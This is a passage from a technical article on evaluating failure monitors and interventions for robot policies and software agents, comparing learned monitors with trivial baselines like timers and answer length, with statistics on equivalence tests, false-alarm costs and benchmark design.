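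Interrupting the robot was not enough to produce these gains. On a third of the hammer runs, pausing the arm or making it repeat a constant movement changed the success rate by less than two points. Letting the simulator-based planner take over at every alarm lowered success by about 15 points, though this figure is less reliable because the researchers had not saved the individual pairs. On the other three tasks, neither the corrector nor the retreat produced a detectable gain. On one of them, the share of successful runs that turned into failures was 12.6 points higher with the retreat than with a plain re-run.

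A more selective alarm did not help either. Some runs that trigger an alarm would recover without intervention, so Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize these runs and withhold the intervention. Withholding it improves outcomes only if the share *s* of suppressed alarms that come from such runs satisfies *sβ* > (1 − *s*)*ρ*, or *s* > *ρ*/(*ρ* + *β*). For the hammer task, this threshold is 0.635/0.926, or 68.6%. The best classifier reached 63.3%, even though its AUROC on the task was 0.83.

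A complete second attempt might do better than every version Sheng and colleagues tested. In their calculation, 46% of runs fail, and a retry would rescue 43.2% of those if the robot could detect the failure at the end of the run and reset the scene. That would raise the success rate by 19.9 percentage points, but they did not test such a system. Their other results come from one policy in one simulator, and mostly from the hammer task. The corrector had no camera input and had learned partly from rescues that began with a retreat, so a corrector that can see the scene might outperform the script.

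### No difference detected, or equivalent

The timer's lead of about two points over the learned pipeline is small enough to be chance. That alone does not make the two equal, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains a standard way to test for practical equivalence. The researcher first chooses a margin within which a difference would not matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a true difference beyond the margin in the timer's favor, and a second test does the same for the pipeline. The two methods count as equivalent only if both differences are ruled out at the 5% level. This gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

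Sheng and colleagues had set the equivalence margin at 5 points before running the test scenes. They compared the timer and retreat with the learned pipeline in two ways, because the methods had run in separate rounds and the unaided success rate drifted between rounds. In eleven rounds of identical code on the same hammer scenes, that rate varied by 14.5 points. When they compared success rates with the intervention directly, the timer was ahead by 0.7 points, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to 4.0, within the margin. For the other comparison, they first subtracted each round's unaided rate, which removes shared drift but adds the random error of the unaided runs. The timer was then ahead by 1.9 points, and the interval extended beyond the margin. The researchers had decided to state the weaker conclusion whenever the two comparisons disagreed, so they reported no detected difference and did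 not claim equivalence.

They also reran both methods in a single round of 972 pairs each. The timer was slightly ahead on both measures, but again they could not claim equivalence. Only one of the four intervals from the two rounds fell inside the margin. For somebody deciding whether to build the learned pipeline, the lower end of that interval matters most, because it makes a pipeline advantage of more than about three points unlikely. The five-point margin is generous. It is more than a third of the 13.5-point gain, so even a finding of equivalence would have left room for a useful difference.

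A larger sample or a less noisy measure can settle whether a predictor improves on a simple baseline. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) tested whether failure predictors for coding agents add anything to knowing how many other models fail the same software issue and which model is running, neither of which depends on the run. All 18 predictors passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 in AUROC. Adding one predictor's score, for example, changed the AUROC by −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0.000. The result covers only simple text classifiers and a small language model on one benchmark, so a stronger predictor could still add something.

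### Wrong advice as a control

When the intervention is advice, a plain retry controls for the second attempt, and deliberately wrong advice controls for the content. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) used both controls with a language model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. After a failure, a lookup table added instructions for that type of failure to the prompt (for example, to grasp the object before lifting it), and the model wrote a new program for the same scene.

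On 252 initial failures, the model succeeded within five retries in 85.3% of cases when given instructions matched to the diagnosed failure, and in 68.3% with no feedback. It succeeded in 86.1% of cases both with instructions for a different type of failure and with one fixed set of instructions per task. The instructions clearly helped, but diagnosing the failure added no detectable benefit. The 95% interval for the difference between matched and mismatched instructions runs from −6.3 to 4.8 percentage points, so Aphale and Singh do not claim the two are equivalent. On 700 new scenes, giving the fixed instructions from the first attempt led to 92.4% overall success, compared with 89.6% for matched feedback, and required no failure detector to choose the instructions.

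General advice can also lower the success rate. One task required the robot to grasp a nut by its rim, but the standard instructions were to grasp objects at the centre. Success within five retries fell from 97.5% without feedback to 82.5% with it.

Corrections in words helped vision-language-action models even less. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, re-ran 390 failed episodes of three such models. A plain retry with new random numbers rescued 28.2%, a written correction of the mistake 12.8%, and a correction with its content reversed 11.8%. The comparison with the retry is somewhat unfair, because the corrected runs kept the random numbers from the failed episodes. The comparison between real and reversed corrections doesn't have this problem, and the two did about equally well, so the models probably made little use of the content.

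### The break-even false-alarm rate

An intervention can also waste time and effort without changing the final outcome. To account for this, *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,562 simulated robot runs with two vision-language-action models and saved the complete state at regular intervals. It then resumed from the saved states, either with the original policy or after a scripted recovery in which the arm stops, opens its gripper if needed, and pulls back. This produced 128,340 simulated branches.

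The branches show when help was still possible. In the main test of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them had a saved state from which the policy had at least an even chance of success by simply continuing. With the scripted recovery, the number rose to 33. In these runs, the last such state came at a median of step 44 without the recovery and step 64 with it, out of 220 steps. The main monitor, which counts the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between decisions, raised its alarms in failed runs at step 133 on average.

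However, a late alarm doesn't necessarily mean the monitor is bad. Randomly timed alarms also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, because the chance to recover usually ended early.

All 262 failures in the collection ran to the time limit of 220 steps, so a plain step counter had an AUROC of 1.000. The progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 on full runs to 0.637 when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues limited every run to an early window. Most of its apparent accuracy came from the length of the failed runs.

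They then calculated how many false alarms an operator could afford when every alarm stops the run, resets the scene and starts a new attempt. The unit of cost is one reset. Each step costs *c*, set so that a median successful run of 97 steps costs a tenth of a reset. These are the figures for the progress monitor on OpenVLA-OFT:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
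| *d* | Share of failures that trigger an alarm | 0.879 |
| *T*<sub>F</sub> | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| *t*<sub>F</sub> | Average alarm step in failed runs | 133.0 |
| *T*<sub>S</sub> | Average full length of successful runs with a false alarm | 116.0 steps |
| *t*<sub>S</sub> | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 |
| *c* | Cost of a step | 0.1/97 = 0.00103 |
| *C* | Average cost per completed task without alarms | 0.2972 |

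A failed run needs a reset with or without an alarm, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining steps, worth *c*(*T*<sub>F</sub> − *t*<sub>F</sub>). A false alarm costs an unnecessary reset plus a new attempt, 1 + *C*, minus the steps that the interrupted run no longer takes, *c*(*T*<sub>S</sub> − *t*<sub>S</sub>). Correct alarms occur in a share *pd* of attempts and false alarms in a share (1 − *p*)*f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate among successful runs. Setting the total saving equal to the total cost gives the break-even rate:

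*f*\* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *dc*(*T*<sub>F</sub> − *t*<sub>F</sub>) / [1 + *C* − *c*(*T*<sub>S</sub> − *t*<sub>S</sub>)]

In 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail and the monitor catches 121 of them. Each catch saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.090 resets, for a total of 10.8 resets. Each false alarm adds 1 + 0.297 − 0.056, or 1.24 resets, so 8.7 false alarms would cancel the savings. That is a false alarm rate of 1.01% among the 863 successful runs.

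The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, although its threshold was set for 5%. The roughly 63 false alarms add 78 resets and save none. Subtracting the 10.8 resets saved by other alarms leaves a net loss of about 67. About 800 of the 1,000 attempts finish successfully without an alarm, so the loss is 0.0835 resets per completed task, which matches the figure Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues obtained from the individual runs.

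Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate no higher than 2.78% to 3.32% to be worthwhile on these tasks. This limit is low because failures are fairly rare and a reset counts as much as ten typical successful runs. The researchers also tried lower values for a reset, down to two runs, and the progress monitor was still not worthwhile. By the same formula, it would become worthwhile once a reset counted for less than about four fifths of a typical successful run. Such a quick reset might be realistic for a software agent that can restart at the press of a key, but hardly for a robot that needs a person to put the objects back.

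### Monitors compared with no alarm, random alarms and a fixed step

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested several types of monitor, each on up to four sets of runs, for 15 combinations. They also included decoys, monitors that a sound evaluation should expose. One decoy stopped every run at a fixed step, another reversed the progress monitor's score, and a third had access to the true outcomes. The table shows the number of cases in which a monitor was reliably cheaper than each alternative.

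| Monitor | Cheaper than never intervening | Cheaper than random alarms at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real monitors | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Fixed-step stop | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Reversed progress monitor | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Monitor with access to the outcomes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The real monitors looked far better on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, passing 61 of 75 comparisons across five measures. These comparisons overlap heavily because the same monitors and runs appear in many of them.

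Random alarms were a poor reference for cost. They cause unnecessary resets and lose money, so a monitor can lose less than they do and still be worse than no monitor. The reversed progress monitor failed every accuracy test but beat random alarms on all four sets. An evaluation of stop-and-reset alarms must therefore include a comparison with never intervening. A robot that cannot finish without help may not have that option, and random requests for help would then be a relevant comparison again.

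The fixed-step timer did best of the simple rules on OpenVLA-OFT. It stopped any run still going at step 168, and its loss relative to never intervening was 0.0038 resets per completed task (95% interval −0.0085 to 0.0348). The progress monitor's loss was 0.0835 (0.0294 to 0.1392). The timer lost so little because few successful runs last that long, but it could not have gained much either. Stopping every failure 52 steps early with no false alarms would save only about 0.0085 resets per completed task.

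Choosing alarm thresholds to minimize cost, rather than to reach a 5% false-alarm rate, gave a similar result. In five of eight combinations of monitor and intervention, the threshold with the lowest cost on the validation runs produced no alarms on the test runs. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor produced a reliable gain on the main tests.

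Learned monitors did better when failures were common. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, and a detector modelled on *SAFE* then did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest improvement was 0.0431 fewer resets per completed task, in a setting where 34% of runs failed. The higher failure rate raises the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) in the formula from 0.16 to 0.52, so the same detector can tolerate about three times as many false alarms. The result is promising but not firm, because this type of detector never reliably improved on not intervening in the stricter comparison behind the table, which allows for similarities between runs of the same task.

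### Alarms that lead to a useful response

For coding agents, the response to an alarm can matter more than the alarm itself. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, 2026) trained a small language model to stop runs that were likely to fail. At a false-alarm target of 25%, restarting the stopped runs from scratch raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Letting the new run inspect and reuse the stopped run's code changes raised it to 71.8%. Reuse helped partly because it limited the damage from false alarms. When a run had been stopped by mistake, the restarted agent failed 27.5% of the time from scratch and 8.8% of the time with the earlier changes.

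With a false-alarm target of 5%, Wang and colleagues' monitor also saved 20.4% of the tokens, while a timer based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. But they compared the two kinds of restart only after alarms from the learned monitor. Testing the restart with reusable changes after a timer would show how much of the 5.2-point gain depends on the monitor, much as the fixed schedule did for the controller of tool-using agents.

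Restarting from scratch may help so little because the alarms mostly mark difficult issues. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with a hypothetical model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy issues and 10% at hard ones. If both kinds are equally common, a score that only separates hard issues from easy ones has an AUROC of 0.90. Yet it flags the failures that a retry would fix only 10% of the time and misses the failures on easy issues, which a retry would fix 90% of the time.

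Where an agent restarts also matters. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* compared two ways of choosing when to abandon a failing coding run and start again. Choosing by measurements of the agent's remaining chance of success raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step that a language model judge had marked as the first mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. At about two thirds of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. The measurements took 331 continuations per run on average, so the first method is a benchmark for better methods and not a practical tool.

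A monitor can instead learn to predict what the intervention would achieve. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and from there tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46%. Quitting was best in 48%, because in many states even the expert could no longer succeed. No threshold on the failure risk can separate these cases, however well calibrated the risk estimate is.

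Zhang and colleagues scored each rule by its regret, the average amount by which its result fell short of the best available action. On states from throughout the runs, handing over every time had a regret of 0.263, slightly lower than the 0.286 of a rule based on predicted failure. A controller trained on the results of the interventions had a regret of 0.088. In another test with the same inputs and learning method, changing the training target from failure to the value of the intervention lowered regret from 0.513 to 0.094.

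The advantage also held when the language model GPT-5.4 replaced the simulated expert. On 300 new tasks, the trained controller handed over 35% of runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. The rule based on predicted failure handed over 48% of runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only available help was having the same model check its work and answer again.

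## What a tie between a trivial rule and a learned method shows

A timer and a learned monitor can get the same score for at least five reasons, and an evaluator can check each one.

| Explanation | Observation that supports it | Observation that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The score rewards an irrelevant cue | The trivial rule drops to chance when the evaluator changes only the labels, the metric or the stopping rule | The trivial rule does as well after such a change |
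| The method's inputs lack the needed information | A method with other inputs does much better on the same cases | Another method with the same inputs does much better |
| There is no headroom | Both scores are close to the best attainable | An oracle or another method scores far higher |
| The sample is too small | The interval for the difference includes differences that would matter | The whole interval lies within a small margin, as in an equivalence test |
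| The cue is valid and useful in deployment | The rule, with its limit set beforehand, predicts failures in new cases from actual use | The rule needs information that no operator has, or its direction changes between settings |

### Checking the explanations

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a clear case of an irrelevant cue in failure attribution, where a method has to name the step at which an agent's run went wrong. A rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. But in most of the failed customer-service runs, the agent had given up, and no single step had made success impossible. The label for such runs marks, by convention, the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and the last-step rule fell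 to near chance on failures of that kind.

A trivial rule can also tie with a learned method because the metric gives partial credit. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Aegis, a benchmark in which a language model must name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a metric that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only an exactly correct list counted, the same predictions scored 1.5% and 20.7%, respectively.

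Missing information is harder to establish. Naagarajan and Streif also asked a language model to judge from the transcript whether a run had failed. Its AUROC was 0.433, while a detector that used the agent's internal activations reached 0.787. They point out that success depended on the final state of a database, and that a successful run could end with the same polite message as a failed one, so the transcript may have lacked some of the information needed. But it contained at least some information that the judge did not use, because its length alone had an AUROC of 0.640.

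Who&When Pro, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, contains a clear example of a lack of headroom. Its makers insert an error into an agent's run, and the method being tested must identify the faulty step. In the runs of one agent, ALFAgent, the written reasoning stops after that step as a side effect of the insertion. A rule that names the last step with written reasoning is therefore right in 310 of 311 runs, and a perfect judge could beat it by only one run. In CoinRun, however, the oracle policies showed that there was headroom.

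Sometimes the simple cue is the best choice. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that retrieves procedures to help a reasoning model and uses generation length to filter them. Entropy did slightly better on one mathematics benchmark (0.600 compared with 0.575), but length had the best average over three benchmarks and took less computation. However, a cue like length has to predict failure in the same direction across tasks. In the customer-service runs, longer transcripts were a sign of failure for an airline (AUROC 0.740), but for a shop, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones (AUROC 0.456).

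### How many cases a comparison needs

An AUROC from a small test varies a good deal by chance. For *n* failures and *n* successes, an approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives its standard error as

SE = √{[*A*/(2 − *A*) + 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) − 2*A*²] / *n*}

where *A* is the true AUROC. If *A* is 0.75, the square bracket is 0.600 + 0.643 − 1.125 = 0.118. With 50 failures and 50 successes, the standard error is √(0.118/50), or 0.049. With ten of each, as in the smallest robot sets, it is about 0.11.

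Suppose a timer has an AUROC of 0.70 and a monitor has 0.75, each on 50 failures and 50 successes. If they ran on separate cases, the 95% interval for the difference would be −0.09 to 0.19. Running both on the same cases removes some of the noise, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. But even if the two AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would be −0.01 to 0.11, which still includes zero. If the timer and monitor use different information, their estimates will usually be less correlated, which makes the interval wider.

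In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in AUROC at the 5% significance level. The table gives the number of failures needed when the weaker score has an AUROC of 0.80. An equal number of successes is also needed.

| True difference in AUROC | Correlation of 0.3 between scores | Correlation of 0.8 between scores |
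|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,807 | 909 |
| 0.04 | 693 | 225 |
| 0.06 | 304 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 107 | 36 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Real evaluations may need even more, because repeated runs from the same starting scene are less informative than independent ones.

Naagarajan and Streif blame limited data for an earlier tie between their activation-based detector and a transcript-similarity detector. With only 21 successful runs for reference, their scores differed by 0.024, with intervals about 0.2 wide. The detectors separated on larger test sets. More data may not fully explain the separation, because some of the tests also changed the model that played the customer. When a local model replaced GPT-4o in that role, the transcript-similarity detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation-based detector's rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

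### Equal scores from different cues

Even a well-established tie does not show that the learned method uses the same cue as the trivial rule. In this invented example, a timer and a learned monitor rank eight attempts, with a rank of 8 meaning most suspicious.

| Attempt | Outcome | Timer | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 8 | 7 |
| B | failed | 7 | 6 |
| C | failed | 6 | 1 |
| D | failed | 1 | 8 |
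| E | succeeded | 5 | 3 |
| F | succeeded | 4 | 4 |
| G | succeeded | 3 | 5 |
| H | succeeded | 2 | 2 |

The timer and the monitor each rank the failure above the success in 12 of 16 pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75, but the correlation between their ranks is zero. The timer misses D, which failed quickly, and the monitor misses C. Taking the higher of the two ranks for each attempt would put all four failures above all four successes.

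Two scores can also agree almost everywhere and differ on the case that matters most.

| Attempt | Outcome | Timer | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed, ran out of time | 8 | 8 |
| B | failed, ran out of time | 7 | 7 |
| C | failed, ran out of time | 6 | 4 |
| D | failed, refunded the wrong customer | 4 | 6 |
| E | succeeded | 5 | 5 |
| F | succeeded | 3 | 3 |
| G | succeeded | 2 | 2 |
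| H | succeeded | 1 | 1 |

Here both AUROCs are 0.94 and the correlation is 0.90. An operator with time to review three attempts would find the wrong refund with the monitor but not with the timer. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it counts all failures equally.

Xu and Gao found a tie between two methods whose successes were nearly unrelated. The methods were tested on AFTraj, a benchmark of 163 failed runs in which a method must name the first faulty turn. GPT-4.1 read the whole run so far, while a simple classifier read only the words of the current turn. Each named the correct turn in 82 runs, but both were correct in only 36. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be correct in about 41.

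GPT-4.1 did better on failures the agents caused themselves (54.5% compared with 20.0%), and the classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% compared with 48.1%). The two gaps cancel because inserted errors make up 66% of the test set. If both kinds of failure were equally common, GPT-4.1 would lead by about 8 points. These gaps may be due to the type of task rather than the origin of the error, since all the coding failures in the set were inserted and most of the failures in agentic tasks were not.

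To find out whether a method depends on a cue, researchers have to change the cue and keep everything else the same. Xu and Gao did this by adding plausible reasoning after the faulty step in the ALFAgent runs, so that the reasoning no longer ended at that step.

| Method | Accuracy on original runs | Change with added reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | −9.0 |
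| Word classifier that reads one step at a time | 100% | −9.0 |
| Two 8B judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels | 99.7% to 100% | −30.9 and −35.7 |
| Two 1.5B judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels | 99.7% to 100% | −97.7 and −99.0 |

The last three rows are practically tied on the original runs. The word classifier has no information about where the reasoning stops, so its loss of 9 points shows roughly how much damage the extra text does by itself. The fine-tuned judges lost far more, which means they had relied on the stopping point. But at most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new stopping point, so checking only whether their answers followed the cue would have missed this dependence.

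*U-Space* used a similar intervention on length, padding reasoning traces with filler and checking that the model's answer stayed the same. Scores that add up the improbability of the tokens rose as the filler grew, while scores that average it moved towards the filler's average. Since the answer's correctness had not changed, these changes reflect sensitivity to the padding.

This kind of test has been used for longer in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that read only the second sentence do better than chance on some datasets. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) edited the first sentence so that the correct answer changed, and concluded that models trained on both sentences did use the first. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial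 Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on the partial input.

A trivial rule's failure does not guarantee that a benchmark is sound either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes simple patterns that appear only in the full input. A rule based only on step count could fail for a similar reason if long runs meant failure in one task and success in another. A rule that used both the task and the step count would then succeed.

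### Measuring what a learned score adds

Someone who already has a timer needs to know what the monitor would add to it. Medical statisticians face the same problem with new blood tests. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, argue for comparing a model that has the established predictors with a model that has those predictors plus the new one. Comparing the old predictor with the new one on its own answers a different question. For a timer and a monitor, the procedure is as follows:

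1. On development data, fit the outcome on the trivial cue, for example with a logistic regression: log-odds of failure = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × steps.
2. Fit it again with the learned score included: log-odds of failure = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × steps + *b*₂ × score.
3. Freeze both models, run them on new cases and measure the gain in AUROC.

If the score adds nothing, *b*₂ is zero. Vickers and colleagues recommend testing this with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the two models fit the data. The usual test for a difference between AUROCs works badly here. In their simulations with 500 patients, it gave a false positive less than 1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In one setting with a real contribution, it detected it in 12% of simulations, compared with 60% for the likelihood-ratio test. A non-significant difference in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a monitor adds nothing.

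The AUROC gain is still useful for measuring the size of an improvement, but *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* points out that even a significant new predictor may barely raise an AUROC that is already high. This would apply to a monitor added to a near-perfect timer.

The model in step 1 must also be flexible enough to capture how risk varies with the cue. If the risk of failure jumps after step 40 but the model allows only a straight line, a learned score that merely tracks elapsed time can improve the fit by adding the missing jump. Li and colleagues, in their *EgoOddball* audit of robot monitors, therefore recommend giving the baseline the same capacity as the extended model. With ideal models, the average gain in log probability assigned to the true outcome equals the conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *V* | *Z*), which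 is the information that the monitor's input *V* provides about the outcome *Y* once the cue *Z* is known. This quantity is zero for any score computed from elapsed time alone.

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much uncertainty methods add over response length in systems where several language model agents revise their answers after reading one another's. The paper's own score, also called UMAS, combines sequence probabilities from the whole exchange. The figures are averages over 20 combinations of model, system and dataset.

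| Score | AUROC alone | AUROC gain when added to length |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.663 | – |
| Sequence probability | 0.621 | 0.018 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.617 | 0.041 |
| UMAS | 0.745 | 0.056 |

Predictive entropy, another score based on token probabilities, does worse than length, but combining the two does better than length alone. Sequence probability has almost the same AUROC as predictive entropy, but combining it with length helps less than half as much, probably because of its length bias.

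### Two tests of frozen robot monitors

In *EgoOddball*, Li and colleagues tested what camera images add to a robot failure monitor. They fitted three models on earlier simulated runs. The first used only the task and the elapsed time, the second also used the arm's position and past actions, and the third added a novelty score, which measures how far the current image is from images of successful runs. They then froze the models and set a target that the images should raise AUROC by at least 0.02. They compared only runs still in progress at a quarter of the time limit, where elapsed time has an AUROC of 0.500 within each task.

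The plan required at least five successes and five failures per task at that point. In the first test, which had 416 new runs, one of the four tasks had only four successes left because 68 of its runs had already succeeded. The test therefore did not meet the condition, and Li and colleagues did not add runs to fix this. They report the figures, 0.715 without images and 0.726 with them, only as a description. The interval for the difference, −0.005 to 0.028, includes both zero and the target, so the result would have been inconclusive even if the condition had been met. Most of the improvement over the elapsed-time baseline came from the arm's position and actions.

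The second test used 1,248 new runs on two tasks, moving a carrot and moving a spoon. Adding images raised the average AUROC from 0.7717 to 0.7752, a gain of 0.0035 (interval 0.0007 to 0.0062). The gain is probably real, but even the upper end of the interval is less than a third of the target. The images helped slightly with the spoon (+0.008) and not with the carrot (−0.001). The interval is narrow because the two models share nearly all their inputs, which removes most of the noise from the comparison.

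The result rules out a gain of 0.02 for this monitor on these two tasks, each with 24 fixed starting configurations, but it does not measure the value of vision in general. The robot's controller uses camera images to choose its actions, so the record of past actions already contains visual information. Image novelty is also a crude signal, and a monitor trained to recognize a slipping object might add more.

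A monitor can depend heavily on its images even when they hardly improve its predictions. When Li and colleagues gave the frozen model from the first test a black image instead of the real one, 28% of its alarm decisions at the quarter point changed.

An ensemble had a similarly small effect in another part of the study. Five networks predicted the robot's next movement, and the score measured how far the actual movement departed from their predictions. Adding this score to data on the task, elapsed time and motion raised the AUROC by 0.0099 (interval 0.0009 to 0.0183), again less than 0.02. The ensemble's advantage over a simple linear model trained on the same data was only 0.0018, with an interval that included zero.

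### Whether a tie makes the benchmark worthless

When a timer matches a learned monitor, a high score alone cannot show that the monitor detected anything going wrong. The benchmark is still useful because it measures how well elapsed time and answer length work, and an operator can use both to decide which runs to check. The tie often refutes only the claim that the monitor detected something beyond time and length, such as a slipping object or a doubtful fact.

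The sceptic is right about cues that exist only in the benchmark. One is the point where ALFAgent's reasoning stops, a mark that an operator would not find in a natural failure. Other cues are available outside the benchmark but give the operator no new information. For example, the length-only models for X-ray reports worked largely by identifying the type of question, which the staff already know.

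A timer that works for a simulated robot may not work for a real one. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can end a run as soon as the task succeeds. A real robot needs some other way to detect that it has finished. Without one, its successful runs also continue to the time limit, and the timer raises an alarm in all of them.

Even a flawed benchmark may contain cases that separate the methods. In AFTraj, the word classifier missed 81 failures, and GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of them. The classifier's cue cannot explain those 46 successes, and Xu and Gao found them without collecting new data or labels.

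## Designing evaluations that simple rules cannot pass

Other researchers found many of these weaknesses only after a benchmark was already in use. A designer can look for them beforehand with the same trivial rules, in this order:

1. State the claim precisely enough that a simpler rule could refute it.
2. List the cues that could produce a good score without the claimed ability.
3. Remove each cue, or balance it so that it is equally common among failures and successes.
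4. Run the trivial rules on the finished test set before any learned method.
5. Show that a much better score is possible.
6. Compare the methods under rules fixed in advance.

"The monitor detects that the object is slipping" is a better claim to start from than "the monitor predicts failures", because a timer may also predict failures but has no information about the object. Li and colleagues separate three claims that need different experiments: that camera images improve a prediction, that the monitor depends on those images, and that its alarms lead to better outcomes.

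The labels must also match the claim. Jaeger and colleagues point out that OOD detectors are often tested on whether they can identify images from an unfamiliar source, although their stated purpose is to catch the classifier's mistakes. In such a test, a detector gets credit for not flagging a familiar image even when the classifier got it wrong.

### One critical step in a hundred

Suppose an agent pays 100 invoices, one per step. A fraudster has changed the supplier's bank details on one of them, and the agent will pay that invoice unless it asks a human. The agent can ask about at most ten invoices, and asking helps only on the fraudulent one. The claim being tested is that an uncertainty score can identify the invoice the agent is about to get wrong.

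If the fraudulent invoice is equally likely to come at any of the 100 steps, a rule that ignores the content and asks at ten of them succeeds 10% of the time, whether it picks the first ten, the last ten or a random ten. The random baseline should always use all ten requests. An agent that asks with a 10% chance at each step, and stops after ten requests, averages only 8.8 requests and succeeds 8.8% of the time.

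If the fraudulent invoice always comes in the last ten steps, a timer that starts deferring at step 91 succeeds every time, while random deferral still succeeds 10% of the time. The best timer's success rate is the sum of the ten largest values of *p*<sub>t</sub>, the probability that step *t* is critical. Evaluators can calculate this rate before running a monitor, as they can with the length-only ceiling for robots.

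If 200 tasks use each of the 100 possible positions for the critical step exactly twice, any timer that picks ten positions will catch 10% of the critical steps. If the positions were drawn at random instead, the ten most common would hold about 24% of the critical steps by luck, so a timer tuned on the test set would look better than chance.

Every run should also continue to step 100, even after the agent has paid the fraudster. If runs ended at that mistake, a timer that made requests only in the last ten steps would still succeed 10% of the time, but it would average only one request per run, because nine in ten runs would end before its first request. Choosing ten steps at random would average 5.5 requests for the same success rate, so the timer would look much more efficient. A fixed horizon takes more computing time, and it requires judging cases that don't arise when an operator stops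 the run at success, such as a robot that completes its task and then knocks the object over.

Designers need to control the content of the invoices as carefully as the position of the fraudulent one. If only one invoice mentions new bank details, a keyword search finds it with a single request. If 49 honest suppliers have also changed their details, the search flags 50 invoices, and using ten requests on those at random catches the fraudulent one 20% of the time. If all 100 invoices had new details, this would fall to 10%, but no real company receives a batch like that.

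An oracle that knows the critical step succeeds every time with one request. This shows only that the scoring works, because the invoices might not contain enough information to recognize the fraud. To check whether they do, the designer can ask accountants to find the fraud in the same documents, or train a classifier on labelled invoices of the same kind. If either catches 70%, the invoices contain enough information to do much better than 10%.

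The test also needs enough tasks to distinguish a method from random deferral. The success rate of random deferral is known exactly here, so only the method's rate has a sampling error. If a method succeeds in 20% of 200 tasks, its 95% interval is about 14% to 26%, which excludes the chance rate. With 50 tasks, the interval would be about 9% to 31%, which includes the chance rate.

Using a single critical step also excludes the benefit of early help that random requests probably had in CoinRun, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where early help works.

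### Right and wrong answers of equal length

For text, a designer can pair a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question, both with the same number of tokens. A method passes a pair if it gives the wrong answer the higher uncertainty score. The length rule gives both answers the same score, so with ties broken at random it passes half the pairs on average. Rules based on the question's topic or difficulty do no better, because both answers respond to the same question.

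Roughly matching the lengths of the right and wrong answers is not enough. If the designer accepts differences of up to 5% and the wrong answer is always one token longer, a rule that picks the shorter answer will get every pair right. When exact matches are scarce, the wrong answer should be the longer one in exactly half of the inexact pairs.

Both the right and the wrong answer should come from the model under test, which means sampling it repeatedly. Padding the shorter answer or having another model write the wrong one may introduce a new cue, since a classifier could learn to recognize the padding or the other model's style.

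Matching right and wrong answers to the same question excludes many of the failures. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each. It is always right on 400 of them, always wrong on 300, and right half the time on the remaining 300. Only this last group can supply pairs, so matching leaves out 3,000 of the model's 4,500 wrong answers. Methods based on disagreement also tend to miss these errors.

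People should check the labels on at least a random sample of short and long answers. A grader that marks down long answers would create the link between length and error that the pairs were meant to remove. Word overlap created this link in the hallucination tests.

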